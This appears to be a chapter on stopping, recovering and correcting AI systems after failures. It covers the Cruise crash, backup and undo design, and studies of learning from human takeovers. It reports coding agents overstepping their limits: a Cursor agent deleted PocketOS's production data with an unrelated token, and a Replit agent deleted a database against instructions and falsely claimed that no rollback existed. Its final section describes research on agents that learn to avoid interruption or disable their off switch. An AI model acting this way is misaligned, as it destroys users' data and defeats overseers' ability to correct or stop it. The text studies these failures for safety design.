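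In practice the switch has to act earlier, because it doesn't check continuously. If it checks every 0.2 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the switch must act whenever a check finds the car less than 17 metres away. The AI might also accelerate between checks. At 5 metres per second squared, the car would cover 2.1 metres before the next check and reach 11 metres per second, where it needs 17.6 metres to stop. The limit then rises to 19.7 metres.

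The guarantee also depends on the road. If rain halves the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A switch designed for dry roads would act at 15 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Designers can assume the worst road they expect, but then the simple controller will often brake unnecessarily. Speed has an even larger effect. On a dry road, the car needs 50 metres at 20 metres per second, more than three times the distance it needs at 10 metres per second.

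The weak point is usually perception. The switch depends on information about where the obstacle is, which in a self-driving car normally comes from another AI component. If that component fails to detect the wall, both the switch and the simple controller will operate as if the road were clear. A separate radar that measures only distance would help, since it is less likely to fail in the same way.

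The same reasoning can apply to money. Suppose the bank can absorb $400,000 of bad loans, the model pays out up to $100,000 an hour, and staff need an hour to take over. If the loans since the last full check reach $300,000, the switch has to act, even if no one has found a bad loan. Such a switch is much harder to build for an agent that writes emails, because nobody can calculate when a conversation with a customer is about to become unrecoverable.

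### When stopping is dangerous

The braking example assumes that a stationary car is safe, but many systems can't safely stop. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air to investigate a software fault, so the fallback has to keep it flying, usually in a simpler control mode, until it can land. A ventilator that detects an error in its own software should continue at a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm, because switching off could kill the patient within minutes.

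Insulin pumps show how narrow the safe range can be. Some pumps adjust the dose automatically using a glucose sensor. If the sensor fails, adjusting the dose from bad readings could give the patient far too much insulin, but stopping insulin altogether can make someone with type 1 diabetes seriously ill within hours. Several such pumps therefore return to a steady rate that the patient and doctor chose in advance. This rate is less precise than the automatic dose but tolerable for a while in most circumstances.

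In essential services, the same problem affects many people at once. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand every second, so operators need another method ready before they switch off faulty balancing software. Holding every power station at its last setting might work for a few minutes, but not through the evening peak.

Stopping a process can have irreversible side effects. If control software cuts the heat to a glass furnace, for example, the molten glass can harden and ruin the furnace. ISO/IEC warn that designers should consider such effects carefully in material processing and manufacturing. They count control as effective only if it works as intended, uses the right control points and has acceptable side effects. An emergency stop that works as intended can therefore still be ineffective if its effects on the machine's surroundings are unacceptable.

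### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi, which had no passengers, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with California's Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines both firms' findings into a detailed timeline.

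The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then began to accelerate 0.05 seconds later. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition". The car sped up to 7.7 miles per hour. At 3.8 seconds, the left front wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and brought the car to a final stop at 8.8 seconds. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

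Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The taxi did what its designers had specified for a different situation. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

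A remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the centre. He is surely right for a car that has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian. The fallback itself would then require human approval, which designers can easily overlook because they think of the fallback as the safe option.

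The term "minimal risk condition" may encourage that mistake. Koopman points out that the industry standard defines it only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the collision. In its order, the department said the pullover had increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and accused Cruise of not disclosing that maneuver. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but that connection problems probably interfered and Cruise's staff never pointed out the dragging.

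### Choosing the safe state

Pulling over is often the right response after a minor side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another collision. It was dangerous here because someone was under the car.

| Situation | If the system simply stops | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi's camera fails on a quiet street | Little harm | Stop and call for help |
| A taxi's software fails on a railway crossing | A train may hit the taxi | Clear the tracks, then stop |
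| A taxi may have a person underneath | It avoids dragging them | Stay still until somebody has checked |
| An aircraft's autopilot software fails | The pilots suddenly have to fly by hand | Keep flying in a simpler mode and land |
| An insulin pump loses its glucose sensor | The patient may become ill within hours | Give a preset dose and sound an alarm |
| A loan model's credit feed freezes | Applicants wait | Hold applications and have staff handle urgent ones |

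The system has to tell these situations apart before it can choose an action, and it may be least able to do so just after something has gone wrong. Cruise's software in effect had to decide whether the car had been hit from the side or had a person under it. Waiting would have been tolerable in either case, at least for a few seconds, but pulling over was tolerable only if nobody was underneath. When the evidence is unclear, designers should prefer an action that is acceptable under every plausible explanation.

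If no action meets that standard, they have to compare risks. Suppose staying in the lane for 30 seconds, while a remote worker checks the cameras, carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of another collision as harmful as dragging a person. The car should then move immediately only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. If the car has just hit a pedestrian and can't find her, it has no basis for assuming the chance is that low.

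A safe state can also become unsafe. A car that stops on a motorway may be safe for only a few seconds before traffic approaches from behind, and an insulin pump's preset dose may become wrong when the patient eats or exercises. Every fallback therefore needs a time limit and a next step. For a stopped taxi, the next step might be to call a remote worker within ten seconds and, if no one answers, to call the emergency services.

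## Undoing damage and restoring service

Stopping a system leaves everything it has already done in place. If a loan officer pauses the bank's model on the day the credit feed freezes, the bad loans are still on the books, some of the money has left the bank and some applicants have refusal letters. Recovery usually follows this order:

1. Contain the damage so that it stops growing.
2. Establish from logs what the system did.
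3. Restore the earlier state, or compensate for what nobody can restore.
4. Check the result.
5. Resume the service in stages.

Containment comes first because other programs may still be acting on the halted model's decisions. Payments it approved before the pause might be queued for the overnight run, so the bank has to hold that queue. Staff should also copy the damaged records before repairing anything, so they can return to that copy if the repair goes wrong.

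### Working out what the system did

An effect log records what a system changed outside itself. At the loan desk, each entry would need the time, the exact action, the values before and after, the age of the credit data and the payment system's reply. Without the earlier values, someone reversing the model's decision to set a credit limit to $5,000 couldn't tell from the log what the limit had been.

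The log also has to cover actions that may or may not have happened. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes recovery software that marks each of an agent's actions as "pending" before it starts and as "completed" or "failed" afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the pending entry shows staff which action to check. A log written only after each action would not include a payment made just before the crash.

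### Which effects anyone can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | The model reads a credit history |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | The model changes an internal risk score |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | The model charges a fee twice, and the bank refunds one |
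| Hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | The model pays out a bad loan, and the bank has to negotiate to get the money back |
| Irreversible | No action is enough | The model emails an applicant's debts to a stranger |

An action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. If a bank refuses a mortgage and reverses its decision the next morning, the last condition still fails if the applicant has already read the refusal letter and given up on the house.

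An action's class can depend on details that its name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes but not in editors with formatting. Safari didn't restore either kind.

They also labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115, or 57%, irreversible. These are draft labels, and Sufi's own review of 150 tools, done with an AI's help, matched them only about half the time. Where the two differed, the review's class was nearly always the more pessimistic one. Designers who are unsure how to class a tool should probably assume the worse class. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before switching a system on, then controlling them more strictly,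 for example with an approval gate.

### Snapshots, versions, transactions and compensation

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system or file at one moment. Restoring it is simple, but it erases every later change, including good ones. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on a colleague's behalf, and then restored the snapshot, which erased the colleague's edit every time.

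A three-way merge did better. It compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. When the agent and a colleague had edited separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When they had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The test used only a few small text files, but it shows that restoring the old file is the wrong measure of success if other people have edited it in the meantime.

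A snapshot of an agent's files also needs to match what the agent remembers. If engineers restore only the files, the agent may carry on as though the erased work still existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working context and its environment together, and gives the agent a record of earlier attempts so that it doesn't repeat them.

A versioned database keeps each old value when a new one arrives. A bank can then reverse one change to one customer's record without affecting other customers. Keeping old values takes up more storage, and somebody still has to work out which changes were wrong.

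A transaction groups several changes, such as paying out a loan and recording it, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Databases have worked this way for decades, but an agent's actions often involve several companies that share no database. *Atomix* (2026) adapts the idea by separating running a tool from making its effects permanent. The effects become permanent only after the software approves the whole group of actions. This is most useful for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

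If an effect is already permanent, the remaining option is a compensating action. Perera and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. For each completed action in the log, their software finds the opposite action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It runs these opposite actions in reverse order, so that it undoes each step before the steps it depended on.

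Compensation can itself go wrong. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The hotel might refuse to cancel, or might keep a deposit. Perera and colleagues' software treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find an opposite for it. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it seems dangerous because the actions without an opposite include the irreversible ones. It would be safer to list those actions and send them to a person.

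### How much data and how much time

Two measures describe how good a recovery has to be. The *recovery point* is how much recent data an organisation can tolerate losing, measured as a length of time. The *recovery time* is how long restoration may take.

Suppose the bank receives 100 loan applications an hour between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. At 4:30 p.m. an agent wipes the application database. Restoring a snapshot takes two hours. Five employees then re-enter the missing applications from emails and paper forms, spending six minutes on each application.

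| | Daily snapshot at midnight | Hourly snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Applications missing from the latest snapshot | 850 | 50 |
| Time to restore the snapshot | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Time for five people to re-enter the rest | 17 hours | 1 hour |
| Total working time to recover | 19 hours | 3 hours |
| Most applications the bank could lose | 1,000 | 100 |

Hourly snapshots improve both the recovery point and the recovery time here, because most of the recovery time is spent replacing lost data. If the bank can tolerate a recovery point of at most one hour and a recovery time of at most four hours, daily snapshots miss both limits.

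Frequent snapshots don't help if damage goes unnoticed for longer than the bank keeps the snapshots. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. If a faulty agent had been corrupting records for 10 days, every daily backup would contain the damage, and the newest clean copy would be a weekly one, up to 17 days old. A bank that kept only its last 24 hourly snapshots would have no clean copy.

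### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Railway's backups became the subject of a public dispute. One of its customers was PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened on Friday 24 April in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, so it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. In nine seconds, a single command from the agent deleted the live database and the backups that Railway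 kept with it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored from its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

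Accounts of the incident differ on how it ended. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and that both companies confirmed it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again with all its data and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site.

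PocketOS therefore relied on the three-month-old copy only until Railway recovered the database, about two days after the deletion. The 30-hour figure seems to come from Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery. PocketOS had a recovery point of three months on Saturday and almost zero by Sunday night. It presumably still had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered since Friday.

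Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Crane had posted to him on X within 10 minutes of the deletion. If both are right, nearly all of the recovery time was spent reaching someone who knew about the disaster backups and could use them. An emergency contact with the authority to act might have prevented Saturday's disruption, whereas faster storage would have shortened the recovery by only minutes.

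Less than two weeks earlier, another customer had deleted a volume the same way and asked whether Railway had any copy left. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It isn't clear whether a disaster backup could have helped that customer too. But a company can evidently call a deletion permanent because its standard service can't reverse it, even when its engineers can.

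A similar mistake occurred in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

In both cases, people heard that data might be permanently lost, although a copy existed. An agent's claim about what it can undo is only a guess unless the agent has checked, and Lemkin was right to test the claim. Someone in his position should still copy the current state before trying a rollback, because a failed rollback could destroy whatever is left.

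### How long a deletion should wait

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything. The programming interface the agent used had no such delay. Railway added one after the incident and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Delayed deletion hides the data immediately but erases it only when the delay runs out. It helps only if:

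deletion delay > time to notice + time to decide and cancel

Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. Suppose instead that an agent deletes a little-used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, in an office that is closed at weekends. The 48 hours run out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, but staff don't notice until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours after the deletion. They need another three hours to find out what happened and cancel the deletion, which makes them 19 hours too late. With a delay of 72 hours, they would have had five hours to spare.

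The company could get the same protection from an alert that reaches someone over the weekend. A long delay is a problem for data that should disappear quickly, such as a file of customers' passwords that an employee uploaded by mistake.

The delay also has to apply to whoever asked for the deletion. If the agent's token can shorten the delay or empty the bin, the protection works only as long as the agent doesn't try to bypass it. A delay on deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting. An agent that sets every customer's balance to zero hasn't deleted anything, so the balances can be restored only from an older version or a backup.

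### Agents that repair their own mistakes

Operators may want to let an agent undo its own damage because it can work through a log much faster than a person. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that researchers had proposed many rollback mechanisms for agents but almost never measured how well they worked. Several studies have since measured this.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made during simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models resume from the moment after each mistake. To recover completely, a model had to fix the error, leave other data intact and finish the task. If the task involved a customer, the model also had to tell the customer about the error.

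The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, repaired the error in 16% of its attempts without help and in 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Some of the errors were impossible to fix, but even on the customer-service and tool-use tasks where the researchers had already carried out a fix themselves, the best model completed only 54% with guidance.

On average, the models corrected about 2% of errors whether they had no help, were told that they had made an error, or were told where it was. With repair guidance, they corrected 11%. This suggests that alerting most agents to an error isn't enough to get them to fix it, and that a person or another program has to work out the repair. Without guidance, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

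An attempt at recovery can also add to the damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write and run code. When such code fails halfway, its first few actions have already taken effect, but the agent often rewrites the code and runs all of it again. The study examined 143 cases and estimated that about 25% of such recoveries did further harm (95% interval 16% to 34%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, such as placing an order. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. None of this harm had been repaired by the end of the run. Most of the cases involved one simulated shopping application, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

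The difficulty of recovery depends on when the failure occurs. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents at three points in a task. The table shows how often two commercial models recovered on four kinds of task, counting only trials that they completed when nothing went wrong.

| What the agent did after the failure | Failure before the change | Failure partway through | Change made, but confirmation lost |
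|---|---|---|---|
| Tried again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Checked whether the change had happened, then tried again if necessary | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying an action is fine if the first attempt changed nothing. If a payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, retrying charges the customer twice. Checking the result of the first attempt before retrying avoids many of these duplicates, but it helps much less when a change is half finished, because the agent also needs a way to complete or reverse the change.

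The receiving service can prevent duplicates more reliably by ignoring any request whose identifier it has already received. Across 12 kinds of task in which the confirmation got lost, the recovery rate rose from 33% when only some services did this to 97% when all did.

That result is probably optimistic for agents that rewrite their own code. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov let the model choose the identifiers, and it gave a repeated action a new identifier, so the service could not recognise the repeat. If the identifier is instead derived from the content of the request, the service may mistake a second order for a duplicate when the customer really wants both. Identifiers also don't prevent an agent from buying the wrong product the first time.

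Even a competent agent would have to choose between different ideas of a good recovery. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of plans for repairing harm done by an agent. Participants generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. A program trained on these preferences picked better plans than the agent did unaided, by a margin equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. But people who rated the same pair agreed little more often than chance. A quick fix is sensible for a misplaced file but risky after a password is stolen, because the thief may still have access. It therefore seems best for the agent to draft plans and for a person to choose among them whenever the choice could harm customers.

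### Checking the repair and restarting

Completing a task is weak evidence that a model repaired the original error. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the original error in place, including duplicate payments. Some models also fixed an error but later undid the fix, so repairs have to be checked at the end of the run.

The best check uses records that the failure couldn't have affected. While PocketOS was running on its old backup, its newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Comparing the database with Stripe's billing records would identify every missing account. The bank could likewise compare its repaired loan records with the payments that left its accounts, and confirm that changes staff made after the fault are still there.

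*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* argues that engineers should test their rollback procedure. Restoring an agent's old instructions may not be enough if its tools or memory format have since changed. A bank that restores a snapshot onto a spare machine every month will know how long the restore takes and whether the snapshot works.

The bank can then restart in stages. For the first day, the model could score new applications while staff make every decision, which would reveal a feed that is still broken. Next, the model could approve loans under $2,000, with a low daily cap on the total, and return to its normal limits after a week without problems. If the fault was in the feed, the bank can do this without retraining the model. It should keep its copy of the damaged records throughout, because some borrowers won't notice a mistake until their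 first repayment is due.

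## Correcting the system after an intervention

Overriding a decision or restoring a database corrects what has already happened, but the same fault can recur. To prevent that, someone has to find the cause, change the system, check the change and decide when to restore the system's authority.

### Finding the cause

Once the bank has recovered from the frozen credit feed, its engineers can rerun the logged applications with up-to-date credit histories. If the bad approvals disappear, the feed caused them, and retraining the model on the same data would not help. If some remain, the engineers can look for mistakes in the training data, and then for cases where the model's inputs don't contain enough information for a correct decision.

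| Cause | Change | New fault the change could cause |
|---|---|---|
| The feed delivers old credit histories | Data: reject any history more than a day old | Lending stops whenever the feed is slightly late |
| Training records wrongly show that nurses rarely repay | Model: correct the records and retrain | Decisions about other applicants shift too |
| The model approves loans that borrowers can't afford | Rules: cap repayments at 40% of income | The cap blocks retired people with large savings |
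| The model pays out loans overnight, when nobody is watching | Permissions: let it recommend loans but not pay them out | Staff face a backlog every morning |

Engineers can change a rule or a permission in minutes, while retraining may take weeks. The bank might therefore restrict the model's permissions first and relax them once a retrained model passes its checks.

To correct a model, engineers need to know which data it learned from, so the data records that Kieseberg and colleagues ask for have to cover training as well as individual decisions. They warn that when models learn continuously from large amounts of data, even tracking versions becomes very hard.

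Suppose the loan model retrains every night, the feed freezes on Tuesday morning and staff notice on Friday. The versions trained on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday nights all learned from old credit histories, so the bank has to correct the model as well as repair the feed. If it has recorded the training data for each version and the version behind each decision, it can go back to Monday night's model, retrain from there and list the applicants whom the three faulty versions assessed. It should also record who supplied each correction, because if a loan officer misunderstood a rule, the bank will need to find every version trained on her corrections.

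### Training a model on what to avoid

Kieseberg and colleagues call the outcomes that developers train a model to avoid "non-goals". Developers have to express each non-goal as a training goal and supply relevant examples, such as loans that left borrowers unable to pay their rent. The researchers doubt whether such training lasts in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and in systems whose learning an expert influences.

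In an older experiment that supports their doubts, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, replacing catastrophic moves with safe ones, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's blocking decisions and took over permanently.

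The researchers chose several Atari games and defined what counted as a catastrophe in each. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames |

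For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalties but could still make the catastrophic moves. These agents never stopped making them, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win. The likely cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. Once an agent avoids a move, it stops seeing examples of how bad the move is. In one trained Pong agent, the probability of choosing a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

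That agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions when Saunders and colleagues halted its learning and had it always choose its top-rated move. A developer who trains a non-goal into a model therefore has good reason to freeze the model afterwards, or to keep a separate block in place while the model is still learning.

Blocking can also fail when an agent finds a situation that the classifier doesn't recognise as dangerous. Road Runner agents can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early version of the classifier prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

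The researchers looked through the classifier's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. They could make this repair only because they had kept the training data and could inspect it.

Labour was a bigger obstacle. The time a person has to spend is:

time per frame × frames watched per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed for training

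In Pong, collecting the examples of attempted catastrophes took 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 2,700 hours, or 110 days without a break. A classifier that learns from human interventions therefore takes the least human time to train when the system still makes many mistakes.

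### Adding takeovers to the training data

Blocking a move teaches a system what to avoid but not necessarily what to do instead. In *interactive imitation learning*, a person takes over, shows the system how to recover and adds the demonstration to its training data. This helps because a car trained only to imitate good driving has no examples of how to return from the edge of the road, so a small error can lead to a larger one.

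An earlier method, DAgger, used a weighted coin toss at each moment to decide whether the person's action or the learner's took effect. People found it hard to drive a car that responded to the wheel only some of the time, and their corrections could become worse as a result. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the person full control during each correction:

1. The learner drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe situation.
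2. The person takes over by turning the wheel and steers back to safety.
3. The software records the person's actions during the recovery only.
4. The person presses a button to return control.
5. After a set of drives, the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the learners started with 10,000 recorded human actions, then had five rounds of training that each added about 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

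It also requires constant attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead has the robot ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, with a limit on how much of the person's time it uses. This saves labour, but errors the robot is confident about can again go unnoticed.

Imitation also limits the learner to roughly the skill of its teacher. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with rewards. The robot gets a reward only when a classifier judges that it has completed the task. A person can take over with a 3D mouse, and the robot learns from both these corrections and its own attempts. Because it is trained to earn the reward rather than to copy the person, it can find a better method than the one it was shown.

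The robots learned to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials of nearly every task, and in all ten trials of the full shelf assembly. Robots trained by imitation, in most cases with a similar number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%. They also took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

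Without human corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard, even with about ten times as many initial demonstrations. Flipping an object in a pan still succeeded every time. Pan flipping is quick and hard to correct halfway through, so corrections probably help most when a task is slow enough for someone to step in.

### Corrections that mislead

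A correction records what one person did at one moment, and engineers can easily read too much into it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. The participants tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, whereas simulated supervisors in earlier research often intervened as soon as the robot chose a bad action. The participants' corrections were also worse than their ordinary demonstrations, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

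The supervisor's delay in reacting makes it hard to tell which action prompted a takeover. If a robot chooses ten actions a second and its supervisor takes half a second to react, at least five actions pass between the mistake and the takeover. A system that treats every action without a takeover as acceptable will learn from all five. *GAINS* (2026) describes human signals as delayed and inconsistent, and trains robots to allow for the resulting uncertainty. The takeover itself can also do harm. *ROVE* (2026) cites research in which a mismatch between the person's controls and the robot's posture caused sudden jumps and worse behaviour afterwards.

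Rewarding a robot for copying corrections can even train it to act in ways that require correction. Suppose a robot pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, a person takes over, and the software adds a bonus of 1 for the person's action. Reinforcement learning passes part of each reward back to earlier actions. If it passes back 90% per step, pushing the cup towards the edge receives a reward of 0.9 because it led to the takeover.

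Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other counts only success at the task, and the method uses only this second estimate to pass value back to earlier actions. They compared their method with a standard combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on two-armed robots. With their method, the robots put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none for the standard method. The robots also poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven of ten trials, compared with three for the standard method, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

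Luo and colleagues warn that if a person repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the job, the system overestimates how well things were going before the takeover. They found that robots improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise left them to explore.

The same bias can arise in loan decisions. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 50 applicants and wrongly approves 50 others. Many of the refused applicants complain, so the officer reverses 40 of those decisions. Hardly anyone complains about getting a loan, so she catches only five of the bad approvals. Of her 45 corrections, 40 push the model towards approving more loans. If the bank also treats decisions she didn't touch as correct, it will train the model on 45 bad approvals labelled as correct. Checking a random sample of decisions would reduce this bias and also catch the model's confident errors.

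### Learning to avoid the off switch

Interventions can also teach a system to avoid intervention, and some methods do this on purpose. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF as treating the start of every takeover as a negative reward. This penalty is reasonable if the robot can avoid takeovers only by doing its job well, but dangerous if it can also avoid them by hiding from its supervisor or disabling the takeover button.

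The problem can arise without any such penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for bringing one in from outside. Whenever it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting indoors, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

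An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. The formal definition covers any rule for when to interrupt and any behaviour imposed during the interruption. For each combination, there must be a schedule under which the probability that a requested interruption takes effect approaches 1, while the agent's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies from the situations the interrupted agent reaches. The gap in performance must shrink to zero under the strong version of the definition, but only its average over time must do so under the weak version.

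Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next, usually with a discount for delay:

- Q-learning: reward + discount × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + discount × value of the next action *actually taken*

Suppose the robot handles one box at a time, going outside earns nothing by itself, and there is no discount. Leaving aside occasional random moves, the two methods reach these estimates:

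| | Sort indoors | Go outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.6 | 0 + (half of 1 + half of 0) = 0.5 | Stay indoors |

Shutdowns don't affect what Q-learning learns because it updates using the best next action, which is still fetching the box even when the robot is stopped. Sarsa updates using the action that actually comes next, which is often shutting down, so the shutdowns change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

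This works only if the software records an interruption as a change in the robot's action. If the software instead records that the robot tried to fetch a box and earned nothing, Q-learning will also learn a value of 0.5 for fetching.

Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way for an agent to avoid interruption. In a small simulated world described in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that people interrupted during training learned to take a detour to disable the interruption button before returning to earning rewards. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learning methods in a similar world and in a second one, where an agent could drink whisky for a small reward but then often moved at random.

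| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the repair | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Yes | No |

The agents that ignored interruptions also ignored damage to themselves, because interruptions and damage both replace the action an agent chose with another. A designer may be able to get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the off switch as a change to the agent's action, but must make that distinction in advance.

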